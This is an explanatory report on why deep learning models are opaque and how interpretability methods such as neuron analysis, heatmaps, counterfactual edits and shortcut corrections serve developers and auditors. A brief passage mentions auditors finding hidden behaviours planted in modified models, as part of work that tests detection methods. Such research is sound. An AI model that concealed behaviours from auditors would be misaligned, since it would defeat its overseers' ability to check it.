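# Opaque deep learning models and why developers, risk managers and auditors need to interpret them

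## What makes a deep learning model opaque, and who needs to understand it

In deep learning, a programmer writes a large adjustable formula, called a neural network, and a procedure that adjusts it until it fits a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rules that turn an input into an output. Lenders use these models to score loan applications, hospitals use them to read scans, and every modern chatbot runs on one. The models often predict well, but unlike most older software, they are opaque, which means people can see the outputs without being able to explain the reasons for them. This can be as true of the people who built a model as of those who rely on it. Interpretation is any method of finding out what a model's output depends on or how the model computes it. Researchers disagree about how much anyone needs interpretation, as opposed to careful testing of outputs, and the answer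 may well differ by job.

### Training, weights and held-out accuracy

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past loans. Each record contains 20 inputs (income, existing debt, years at the current address and so on) and a label that says whether the loan was repaid. The network contains adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random, so its first predictions are useless. In each round of training, the program runs some loans through the network and compares the predicted probabilities with the labels to compute a penalty, called the loss. The loss is large when the network gave a low probability to what actually happened. The program then uses calculus to find the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. After many thousands of rounds the predictions are good, and no person has chosen any of the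 final values. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that each round updates millions or billions of numbers in a large network.

The weights stay fixed once training stops, but each applicant's input produces a different set of activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes that input.

To test the model, the lender keeps 2,000 of the loans out of training and runs the finished model on them. If it gets 1,840 right, its held-out accuracy is 92 percent. This test exposes a model that has only memorised its training examples. But the 2,000 loans came from the same branches and years as the other 8,000, so a feature that correlates with repayment only in those records, known as a shortcut, will raise accuracy on both sets. The 92 percent is therefore good evidence of how often the model will be right on similar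 loans, but almost no evidence of what its predictions are based on.

### Twenty-one numbers and 2,201 numbers

The obvious remedy is to look at the weights. How much a reader learns from them depends on the kind of model, and two models of the same 20 inputs show the difference. One is logistic regression, a standard statistical method much older than deep learning:

log-odds of repayment = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

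The odds are the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default, and the log-odds are their logarithm. The model consists of 21 numbers, each with a readable meaning. If the weight on years at the current address is 0.1, each additional year multiplies the odds of repayment by about 1.11, whatever the other 19 inputs are. A loan officer can read that weight and object to it. But when two inputs rise and fall together, the fitting procedure may split the weight between them almost arbitrarily, and most readers would also struggle to understand a logistic regression on 20,000 inputs.

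The other model is a small neural network, which puts 100 hidden units between the inputs and the output. Each unit forms its own weighted sum of the 20 inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result on if it is positive and zero if it is not:

hⱼ = max(0, cⱼ + Wⱼ₁x₁ + … + Wⱼ₂₀x₂₀), for j = 1 to 100

log-odds of repayment = b + v₁h₁ + … + v₁₀₀h₁₀₀

The model has 2,201 numbers: 2,000 incoming weights, 100 constants, 100 outgoing weights and one final constant. If the lender publishes them, anyone with a spreadsheet can reproduce every prediction exactly.

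The network's individual numbers are hard to interpret because many different lists of them produce the same predictions. Swapping hidden units 3 and 57, along with each unit's 20 incoming weights, constant and outgoing weight, only changes the order in which the last line of the formula adds its 100 terms, so every applicant's prediction stays the same. The units can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways, all of which give the same model. Even the size of a weight is partly a matter of convention, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weight also leaves every prediction unchanged. The 412th number therefore can't be interpreted the way a logistic regression coefficient can. If the lender trains the network twice from different random starts, the two lists of numbers won't match, even where the predictions agree.

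A further difficulty is that one input's effect depends on the others. Two hidden units are enough to show it. Let x₁ be 1 if the applicant took out another loan in the past year, and x₂ be 1 if the applicant has a fully repaid loan on record; otherwise each is 0. Let the units be h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and let the log-odds be 3h₁ − 2h₂. Working through the four cases gives:

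| | No repaid loan on record | Repaid loan on record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No recent loan | 0 | 0 |
| Recent loan | −2 | +3 |

A recent loan divides the odds by about seven for an applicant with no repayment record and multiplies them by about 20 for an applicant who has one. In a population split evenly between the two groups, its average effect on the log-odds is +0.5, which doesn't match the effect for either group. In the network with 100 units, the effect of income on an applicant's score is a sum over the units that are above zero for that applicant, and all 20 inputs together determine which units those are.

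A logistic regression could do all of this too. A statistician who suspected that recent loans and repayment records interact could add a 22nd number for the combination. But the statistician would have identified and named that combination, whereas the network's interactions are unnamed and may be very numerous. A patient analyst could still learn a lot about a network with 2,201 numbers by varying the inputs and plotting the results. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights and take any text as input. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likewise distinguishes between the arithmetic of a trained network, which is fully known, and the reason that arithmetic produces the observed behaviour, which is not. Its information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* states that "nobody understands how large language models work".

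### What disclosure cures

In *How the Machine "Thinks"*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three kinds of opacity that people tend to conflate when they argue about algorithms: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the scale and character of machine learning itself.

Secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity. A company withholds its model to keep it from competitors, or to stop people from gaming it, as spammers would game a published spam filter. Disclosing the model removes this kind of opacity for whoever receives it. Another kind comes from a lack of technical skill. A rejected loan applicant who receives the 21 numbers of the logistic regression but cannot read them also needs an expert's help or some education. Opacity from scale and character remains even with both disclosure and expertise. Burrell's example was a small network that recognises handwritten digits, whose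 hidden units did not divide the task into steps that a person would recognise, such as looking for a bar or a closed loop. Likewise, a skilled reader with full access to the lender's 2,201 published numbers still cannot say what any one of them means.

Many people who demand transparency are concerned that models are too large to understand, but they ask for disclosure, which addresses the separate problem of secrecy. Disclosure can still help indirectly, because several kinds of interpretation require white-box access, which is permission to inspect a model's weights and activations. Outside auditors often have only black-box access, so they can send inputs and see outputs but can't look inside the model.

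Language models with public weights come close to isolating the opacity that comes from a model's scale and character. Anyone can download the weights of Alibaba's Qwen models, Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, so the weights are not secret, and the people who study them are about as skilled as anyone in the field. In the autumn of 2026, those people disagreed sharply about how much of this opacity there is.

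### The dispute over readable neurons

A language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Much of its computation happens in layers of hidden units like those above, which researchers call neurons. One would naturally hope that each neuron stands for something, so that a list of the active neurons would describe what the model is computing.

For several years most of the field thought this hope was mistaken. The standard reason, given in Anthropic (2023), was that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. A common example was a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neuron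 when doing so causes little interference. If that is right, which concepts share a neuron is close to arbitrary, and researchers have to untangle the neurons before anyone can study them. They did this with sparse autoencoders, second networks that re-express the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. An analyst then studies the second network as a stand-in for the original.

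Early measurements suggested that most individual neurons are hard to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small language model on a 14-point interpretability rubric, and the median score was 0. The same year, an OpenAI project found that about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reopened the question of whether individual neurons can be interpreted, arguing that the field had misread its own evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had started an earlier OpenAI project and helped establish the standard view that the essay disputes. When Cammarata retrained Inception v1 with later architectural improvements, but the same size and training data, nearly all the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, where originally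 almost none had been. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, while another 7 percent or so have two related jobs and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. On this account, much of what had looked like arbitrary mixing developed as neurons began responding to things associated with what they already detected. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters.

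The 90 percent figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing. It should not carry much weight alone, but other evidence points the same way. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported in January that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published in November by Cammarata's colleagues, added measurements on a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations they ranked raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. Using short descriptions written by AI agents, a judge model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy, though this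 test is fairly easy because a rough idea of the neuron's topic would often be enough to pass it. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its activations with values simulated from its description, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. They also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The most useful support from outside Goodfire is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic. They looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel of John. It would count as polysemantic if judged only by what activates it, but in both contexts it pushes the model towards the token "John". In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled,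 a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. That figure counts occasions, not neurons, so it cannot confirm Cammarata's 90 percent, but it weakens the claim that neurons normally mix concepts arbitrarily.

Critics have mostly attacked what people took the essay to imply. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, summarises several responses that *MIT Technology Review* collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of a top model's inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent measure different things. Researchers could have a fair description of most of a model's parts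 and still know very little about what the model does with them.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that many interpretation methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Plausibility is therefore a poor test of a neuron's description, whichever camp produced it. It is much better to test a description by predicting the neuron's activations on new text, or by replacing the neuron and measuring the damage. The November papers, to their credit, run tests of this kind.

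### From readable neurons to an account of a decision

Even if Cammarata is right that every neuron has a short, accurate description, a person who wants to know why a model gave a certain output would still have a great many descriptions to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent, the figure from the Goodfire paper. As models grow, the share of neurons falls but the number rises. In the Gemma 3 family, the share drops from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. In Qwen3, the number rises from 31,000 to 187,000. At five seconds per description, reading 286,000 of them would take about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, for one token.

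Most of those neurons presumably do routine work on grammar and spelling, and a given decision may depend on only a few dozen. The main task is then to find those few dozen, and labels are not enough to identify them. Arora and colleagues built a method that traces which neurons caused an output, so the task may well be feasible. The way models store facts complicates it. Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although the neurons involved are mostly related to the fact. Cammarata also accepts that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

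Even the toy loan model shows why describing a network's parts is not enough to explain its decisions. Its two hidden units can be described perfectly. One is active for a recent loan with a repayment record, and the other for a recent loan without one. But a reader can't tell from these descriptions alone whether a recent loan helps or harms either kind of applicant, because that depends on the outgoing weights, 3 and −2. A reader who knew the whole formula would still have to decide whether a lender may lawfully treat people this way. Explaining a decision requires identifying which grounds made the difference and what would have changed the result. It also requires judging whether those grounds were acceptable, which is not a fact about the network.

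Partial readability can still be useful, because how much someone needs to understand depends on the question they have to answer. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully decompose networks into understandable parts, and now gives more of its effort to narrower questions, such as what caused a particular unwanted behaviour.

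### Producers and consumers

Producers and consumers of a model need to understand it for different reasons. A producer builds, trains, debugs or selects the model, and needs to know why it behaves as it does and what to change. A consumer did not build the model but must rely on it, approve it or check it, and needs to know whether it may be used for a particular purpose and whether someone can answer for what it does. Consumers include risk managers in banks, outside auditors and officials who have to defend decisions based partly on a model's output. One organisation can be both a producer and a consumer. For example, a bank that builds a complaints system on another company's language model is the producer of the system and a consumer of the underlying model.

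The same explanation of why a model produced an output has different value for developers and auditors. A developer told that a scan-reading model relies on a hospital's label in the corner of the image can crop out the label, retrain the model, and see whether the errors stop. If they don't, the explanation was wrong and the developer has lost some time. An auditor can seldom retrain the model, may have no white-box access, and often gets the explanation from the company under audit. A false but plausible explanation therefore tends to harm a developer less than an auditor, who may approve the model because of it.

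Interviews from before the spread of chatbots give some idea of who was using explanations. Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, spoke to about fifty people at about thirty organisations. They found that most explanation methods in use served machine learning engineers debugging their own models, and that few reached the people the models affected. The most common technique was feature attribution, which gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners in industry and sorted the people around a model into builders, breakers and consumers. Breakers are the domain experts, product managers and auditors who look for faults in a model before others depend on it. In this report, breakers who did not help build the model count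 as consumers.

These samples are small and drawn largely from people who worked with the technology. They also record who used explanations, which is a poor guide to who needed them. Engineers had the weights, the training data and the skill to run the methods, so it is not surprising that they got explanations first. Auditors may have been scarce among the users in 2020 because they could do their work without explanations or, just as plausibly, because nobody had yet given them any they could check.

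## Finding out whether a model is right for the wrong reasons

The engineers in those early interviews mostly used explanations for debugging. Developers notice most bugs because the bugs lower a model's score, but they have to look for shortcuts, which raise it.

### How a model can score 95 percent without using the lungs

Suppose a developer trains a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals. Half of the images show pneumonia. Each hospital's technicians put a tag in the corner of the image, and hospital A treats most of the serious cases, so 95 percent of the pneumonia images carry hospital A's tag and 95 percent of the healthy images carry hospital B's. The developer holds out 1,000 images for testing. A model that responds only to the tag, and predicts pneumonia whenever the tag is hospital A's, gets these results:

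| Held-out images | Number | Prediction | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia, tag A | 475 | Pneumonia | 475 |
| Pneumonia, tag B | 25 | Healthy | 0 |
| Healthy, tag A | 25 | Pneumonia | 0 |
| Healthy, tag B | 475 | Healthy | 475 |

A model that diagnoses patients from a tag on each chest image has a held-out accuracy of 95 percent. At another hospital, where every image has the same tag, it gives every patient the same answer and is right half the time. A rival model that used only the lungs would be right 90 percent of the time on both sets of images, but a developer who compared only held-out accuracy would reject it.

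Testing the outputs can expose this shortcut if the developer sorts the images by tag. The accuracies of the four groups in the table average 50 percent, and the worst is 0 percent. The developer might also look through the 50 mistakes and notice that every one has the unusual tag, although the mistakes would be less uniform if the model also used some real evidence from the lungs. Both methods require someone to consider the tag as a possible cause. X-rays also differ in scanner, exposure, file compression and the patient's position, and a model could use any of these as a shortcut too.

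### How researchers found real shortcuts

The example simplifies a real case. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on X-rays from two sources. Pneumonia was the label on 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2 percent of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). AUROC measures how well a test separates two classes, from 0.5 (chance) to 1.0 (perfect). The network's AUROC was 0.931 on held-out images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

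The scores gave reason for concern even without the Indiana data. The network scored 0.931 on the combined images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Much of the combined score therefore came from telling the two sources apart. Ranking patients by hospital, without looking at the X-rays, scored 0.861.

To find out how a network could recognise the hospital an image came from, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do it. It was right on more than 99.9 percent of the images from the two training sources. Heatmaps of this network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. But covering the token would not have removed the shortcut, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with 95 percent certainty. The heatmaps showed what a network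 could use to recognise a hospital, but the pneumonia network may have used different features.

The most convincing evidence came from changing the training data. When Zech and colleagues sampled the images so that pneumonia was 99 times as common at Mount Sinai as at the NIH, the network scored 0.899 on held-out data and 0.641 in Indiana. When they made pneumonia equally common at the two sites, the scores were 0.739 and 0.732. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they rest on only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the pattern is clear. In this case, output tests revealed the shortcut, and interpretation helped explain how it was possible.

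Attribution played a larger part in two other well-known cases. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used heatmaps of a classifier's decisions, grouped by similarity, to show that it recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues.) In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used an attribution method called LIME to show that a network identified wolves by the snow behind them. Both cases encouraged the belief that heatmaps find shortcuts. However, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) points out that such successes have often involved a feature the researchers already knew about or suspected.

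### From a suspicion to a retest

To find and remove a shortcut, a developer can identify a suspect feature, compute attributions, edit images to confirm the suspicion, correct the model, and retest it on data without the shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) followed most of these steps in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, which examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

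They were suspicious because the images with and without COVID-19 came from different sources. Like the developers of several published models, they took the COVID-19 images from a collection of figures in scientific publications and other online sources, and the rest from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. On images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance.

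The next step is to compute attributions, and Integrated Gradients is a common way of doing it. Let S(x) be the model's score for an image x, and let x̄ be a baseline image, usually all black. The method fades from the baseline to the real image in small steps and, at each step, computes the slope of the score with respect to every pixel. A pixel's attribution is its average slope over the fade, multiplied by how far the pixel differs from the baseline:

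attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). The attributions add up to S(x) − S(x̄), and software displays them as a heatmap.

A model with two inputs illustrates what the numbers mean. Let t be 1 if hospital A's tag is present, let s be 1 if there is a shadow on the lung, and let the pneumonia score be 2t + 0.5s, capped at 1. For an image with both features, the uncapped sum is 2.5, so a small change to either input doesn't affect the score and the plain slopes are zero. During the fade, both inputs equal α and the sum is 2.5α, which reaches the cap at α = 0.4. The slope for the tag is 2 for the first 40 percent of the fade and 0 afterwards, which averages 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.2 for the shadow, so a heatmap would be bright at the tag and faint at the lung.

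These attributions are a fair summary of the model, but they don't predict what happens if either feature is removed. The tag has an attribution of 0.8, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, from 1 to 0.5. Removing the shadow doesn't change the score, even though its attribution is 0.2. The attributions also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel has an attribution of zero however much the model depends on it, so a tag in black letters could be missing from the heatmap.

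A developer should confirm what a heatmap suggests with a counterfactual edit, which changes one aspect of an input to see whether the output changes. The heatmaps of DeGrave and colleagues often highlighted laterality markers, the labels that show which side of the body is left or right. When they swapped the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the direction the heatmaps suggested. Because any edit might disturb a network, they also swapped randomly chosen patches of the same size, which had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the shoulder region to the top edge of the image raised the predicted odds too, which suggested that the network used patient positioning as a second shortcut.

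A counterfactual edit requires only black-box access. Once the developer has named a feature, editing it tests the model's reliance on that feature more directly than a heatmap does. Attribution could therefore help mainly by suggesting a feature that the developer would not have thought of.

Removing the feature may leave others that give the model the same shortcut. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* describes networks that still learned differences between data sources after the researchers had cropped every image to the lungs. Retesting on images from a new hospital can also miss the problem, because those images may contain the old shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found the same difference in patient positioning in both of their datasets, so it contributed even to the performance that the model retained in Valencia. The retest therefore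 needs data in which the feature no longer predicts the label.

### Heatmaps when nobody suspects the flaw

Researchers need models with known flaws to test whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. Adebayo and colleagues made such models by planting defects, a method others have since used with language models. They worked with hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag or a pair of vertical stripes, which are easy to see, or a blurred background, which is not.

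Adebayo and colleagues then checked whether each model had learned the shortcut. Suppose a bone-age model assigns 200 unmarked images to classes other than "pre-puberty", the class with the tag. The researchers make a counterfactual edit to each image by adding the tag, and the model now assigns 180 of them to pre-puberty. Its spurious score for the tag is 180/200, or 0.90. They counted a model as defective if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals in every class.

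They compared pairs of heatmaps using a standard index of visual similarity. As a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for Integrated Gradients on the hand X-rays.

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known signal (higher is better) | The defective model's, on images with the signal, and an ideal heatmap that marks only the signal | 0.67 | 0.19 |
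| Unknown signal (lower is better) | The defective and the normal model's, on images without the signal | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| False alarm (lower is better) | The defective and the normal model's, on images with the signal | 0.53 | 0.47 |

A developer who suspects the tag and computes heatmaps for images that contain it has a reasonable chance of seeing the problem, but one who suspects the blur will probably still miss it. False alarms are just as troubling. When an image contained the tag, the heatmaps of normal models tended to highlight it too, although those models barely responded to it. Of the four attribution methods tested, Guided Backpropagation was the best at marking a known tag, with a score of 0.81, but it also had the highest false-alarm score, at 0.68.

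The figures for unknown signals are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps give no warning when the images don't contain the signal, but 0.35 is only weak similarity on their own scale, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. Two normal models trained from different random starts would also produce somewhat different heatmaps, and without knowing how different, we can't tell whether 0.35 is a warning.

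They also tested two other kinds of explanation, with similar results. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but missed the blur even when the user tested for it. The scores for other concepts did not reveal any of the three. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. They can reveal a tag if the user picks a test image with the tag and notices that the top-ranked training images also have it.

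The study's other part tested people. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants that the model might rely on irrelevant signals and told the rest nothing. These were the median answers:

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
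| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group rejected the defective model without a warning, and only the people who saw concept scores rejected it after being warned. I would not call the explanations useless on this evidence, because they lowered the unwarned participants' rating of the defective model from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference. But a rating of 3 is not a reason to stop a release, and people who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3. Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had little or no familiarity with the field. Specialists might do better, though the result for blur suggests that the explanations sometimes contain little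 for them to notice.

### Information that people cannot see

The heatmaps may have contained a warning that people failed to notice. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They first criticized the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues had used. In a test with artificial heatmaps, pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, almost as high as the 1.000 for a perfect heatmap.

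Their alternative replaces the person with a classifier. For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They computed explanations for 70 models of each kind and trained a classifier on them to tell from a single explanation which kind of model it came from. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where guessing would score 0.5.

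All the explanation methods beat guessing. Heatmaps from Integrated Gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on simple two-dimensional shapes, depending on the signal, and between 0.99 and 1.00 on rendered three-dimensional shapes. The scores stayed high even for images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class associated with it. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the heatmaps for those images to show that the model relied on the signal.

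This shows that people in the earlier study failed at least partly because they did not use the information in front of them. It does not show that the information would help a developer, because the classifier had learned from 70 models with exactly the flaw it was looking for, whereas a developer looking for an unknown flaw has one model and no labelled examples. A practical tool would have to recognise kinds of shortcut that were missing from its training, which is much harder. The images were also far simpler than X-rays.

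### Correcting the model

Once a developer has found a shortcut, interpretation may still help to remove it. The best recent comparison is by Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, published in April. They used five image datasets, each with a shortcut: background brightness in coloured squares, a watermark in faces labelled as smiling or not, gender in faces labelled as blond or not, the colour cast of a hospital's slides in tissue with and without tumours, and size in ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. They made two versions of every dataset except the follicles, which gave nine tests.

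The conditions were deliberately harsh. Every dataset except the follicles had 800 training images and 200 validation images, which are used to choose between versions of a model. The smallest groups, in which the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer, had eight training images and two validation images each. On one version of the tumour slides, the uncorrected model scored 99.0 percent in validation and 55.3 percent on a test set with groups of equal size, much like the tag-reading model above.

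Delzer and Bender compared five corrections. Two of them don't use explanations:

- **DFR** retrains only the network's last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from each group.
- **Group DRO** retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors.

The other three draw on interpretation methods:

- **P-ClArC** finds the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the shortcut and projects it out.
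- **RR-ClArC** finds the same direction and penalises the network for being sensitive to it.
- **CFKD** edits each image until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If only the shortcut has changed, the edited image joins the training set with its original label.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups. The methods that need to know each image's group had the correct labels. The first column of results is the average over the nine tests.

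| Method | All nine tests | Tumour slides, version 1 | Tumour slides, version 2 | Follicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 64.7 | 55.3 | 75.4 | 72.5 |
| DFR | 68.8 | 63.2 | 81.8 | 82.7 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 72.6 | 81.0 | 79.2 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 72.1 | 81.5 | 76.6 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 81.3 | 75.1 | 79.8 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 78.7 | 75.4 | 83.9 |

Corrections based on explanations generally did better, and CFKD was the best in six of the nine tests. But most of its advantage comes from the squares and the faces. On the three medical tests it averaged 79.3, less than two points above Group DRO's 77.6, and it brought no improvement on one version of the tumour slides. Delzer and Bender could not work out why, because judging whether an edited slide is realistic takes an expert. CFKD also had help that the other methods lacked, from a teacher network that was trained on data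 without the shortcut and stood in for a human expert. DFR had to reuse images the network had already been trained on, although its inventors recommend using new ones.

People can apply their judgement more simply if the model makes its predictions from a list of named concepts. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) presents a method in which an expert on birds, for example, might remove "beach" from the list a model uses to identify species. Removing the concept is often not enough, because other concepts may carry the same information. The method therefore also retrains the model on reweighted and altered images. It raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by as much as 26 percent.

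All of these corrections assume that somebody has identified the shortcut, and all those in the main comparison except CFKD also require labels showing which images contain it. Delzer and Bender tried to produce these labels automatically with SpRAy, Lapuschkin and colleagues' method of grouping heatmaps. It gave usable labels in five of the nine tests, and was consistently accurate only for the squares. In one of the tests with smiling faces, only six of the 30 images in one small group belonged there. Fully automatic grouping almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew most of the groups by hand. They also knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't would have got the same results.

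Some of these failures may have revealed other shortcuts in the data. On the tumour slides, SpRAy separated out images with a black bar across them, which by chance appeared in only one class. On the blond faces, it tended to group images by background colour. A developer would want to know about both patterns, but they counted against the method because neither was the shortcut that Delzer and Bender had planted. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the networks relied on either pattern.

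Correcting a model with bad group labels can make it less accurate. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC reduced the model's accuracy on the follicles from 72.5 percent to 68.8 percent.

Even with perfect labels, the developer has to choose among many corrected versions of the model, and two validation images per small group are too few to choose reliably. Classifying just one of those images correctly or incorrectly changes the validation average by 12.5 points, so a version can score best by luck. In one of the tests with smiling faces and SpRAy's labels, the version of RR-ClArC that did best in validation scored 57.0 percent on the test set. Another of the top 20 versions would have scored about the same as the 68.7 percent reached by the version chosen with correct labels, but the validation results did not distinguish it from the others.

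More images in which the shortcut does not hold would probably help more than a better correction method. In the follicle dataset, where the smallest group had 93 training images, DFR, the simplest of the five methods, came within about one point of CFKD. The shortcut was also weaker in that dataset, so the number of images may not be the only reason for the small gap. Still, once a developer has identified the shortcut, a hospital can plan and pay for the collection of images without it.

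## Explaining why a language model gave a particular answer

A shortcut in an image classifier affects thousands of predictions, which a developer can sort and count. With a language model, the developer often starts from one strange answer. In one case, researchers asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a 50-line animation script containing a function called randomNum, which computes:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

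Here "random" is a fraction from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down to a whole number. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is from 2 to 11. Gemma usually followed these steps correctly but then gave the user a range of 2 to 9.

A developer who wants to know why a language model gave a wrong answer can change the prompt and see whether the error goes away, use a tool that describes the model's activations, or accept the model's own explanation.

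### Changing the prompt

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) traced the error with an automated system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). An agent (a language model that carries out a task in several steps) edited the prompt, and Gemma answered each version 30 times.

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
| --- | --- |
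| Original, with the names max and min | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Names changed to a and b | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Only max changed, giving a and min | 17% |
| Only min changed, giving max and offset | 7% |
| Names changed to multiplier and offset | 10% |
| Names changed to upper and lower | 57% |
| The function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| A comment added to explain what each name does | 73% |
| An instruction added to look for bugs | 43% |

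The names max and min account for most of the error. Gemma apparently treated them as the limits of the range, although the arithmetic uses them differently. Either name alone adds few errors, while upper and lower, which also suggest limits, cause about two-thirds as many errors as max and min.

With 30 responses per version, a gap of 15 points can easily be chance, so the table doesn't show whether the explanatory comment helps. But the instruction to look for bugs halved the error rate. CHIVE's report on the case lists this result as evidence against the idea that Gemma was ignoring a bug in order to be helpful. That may be right, but the result also means the error depends on the user's request as well as on the names.

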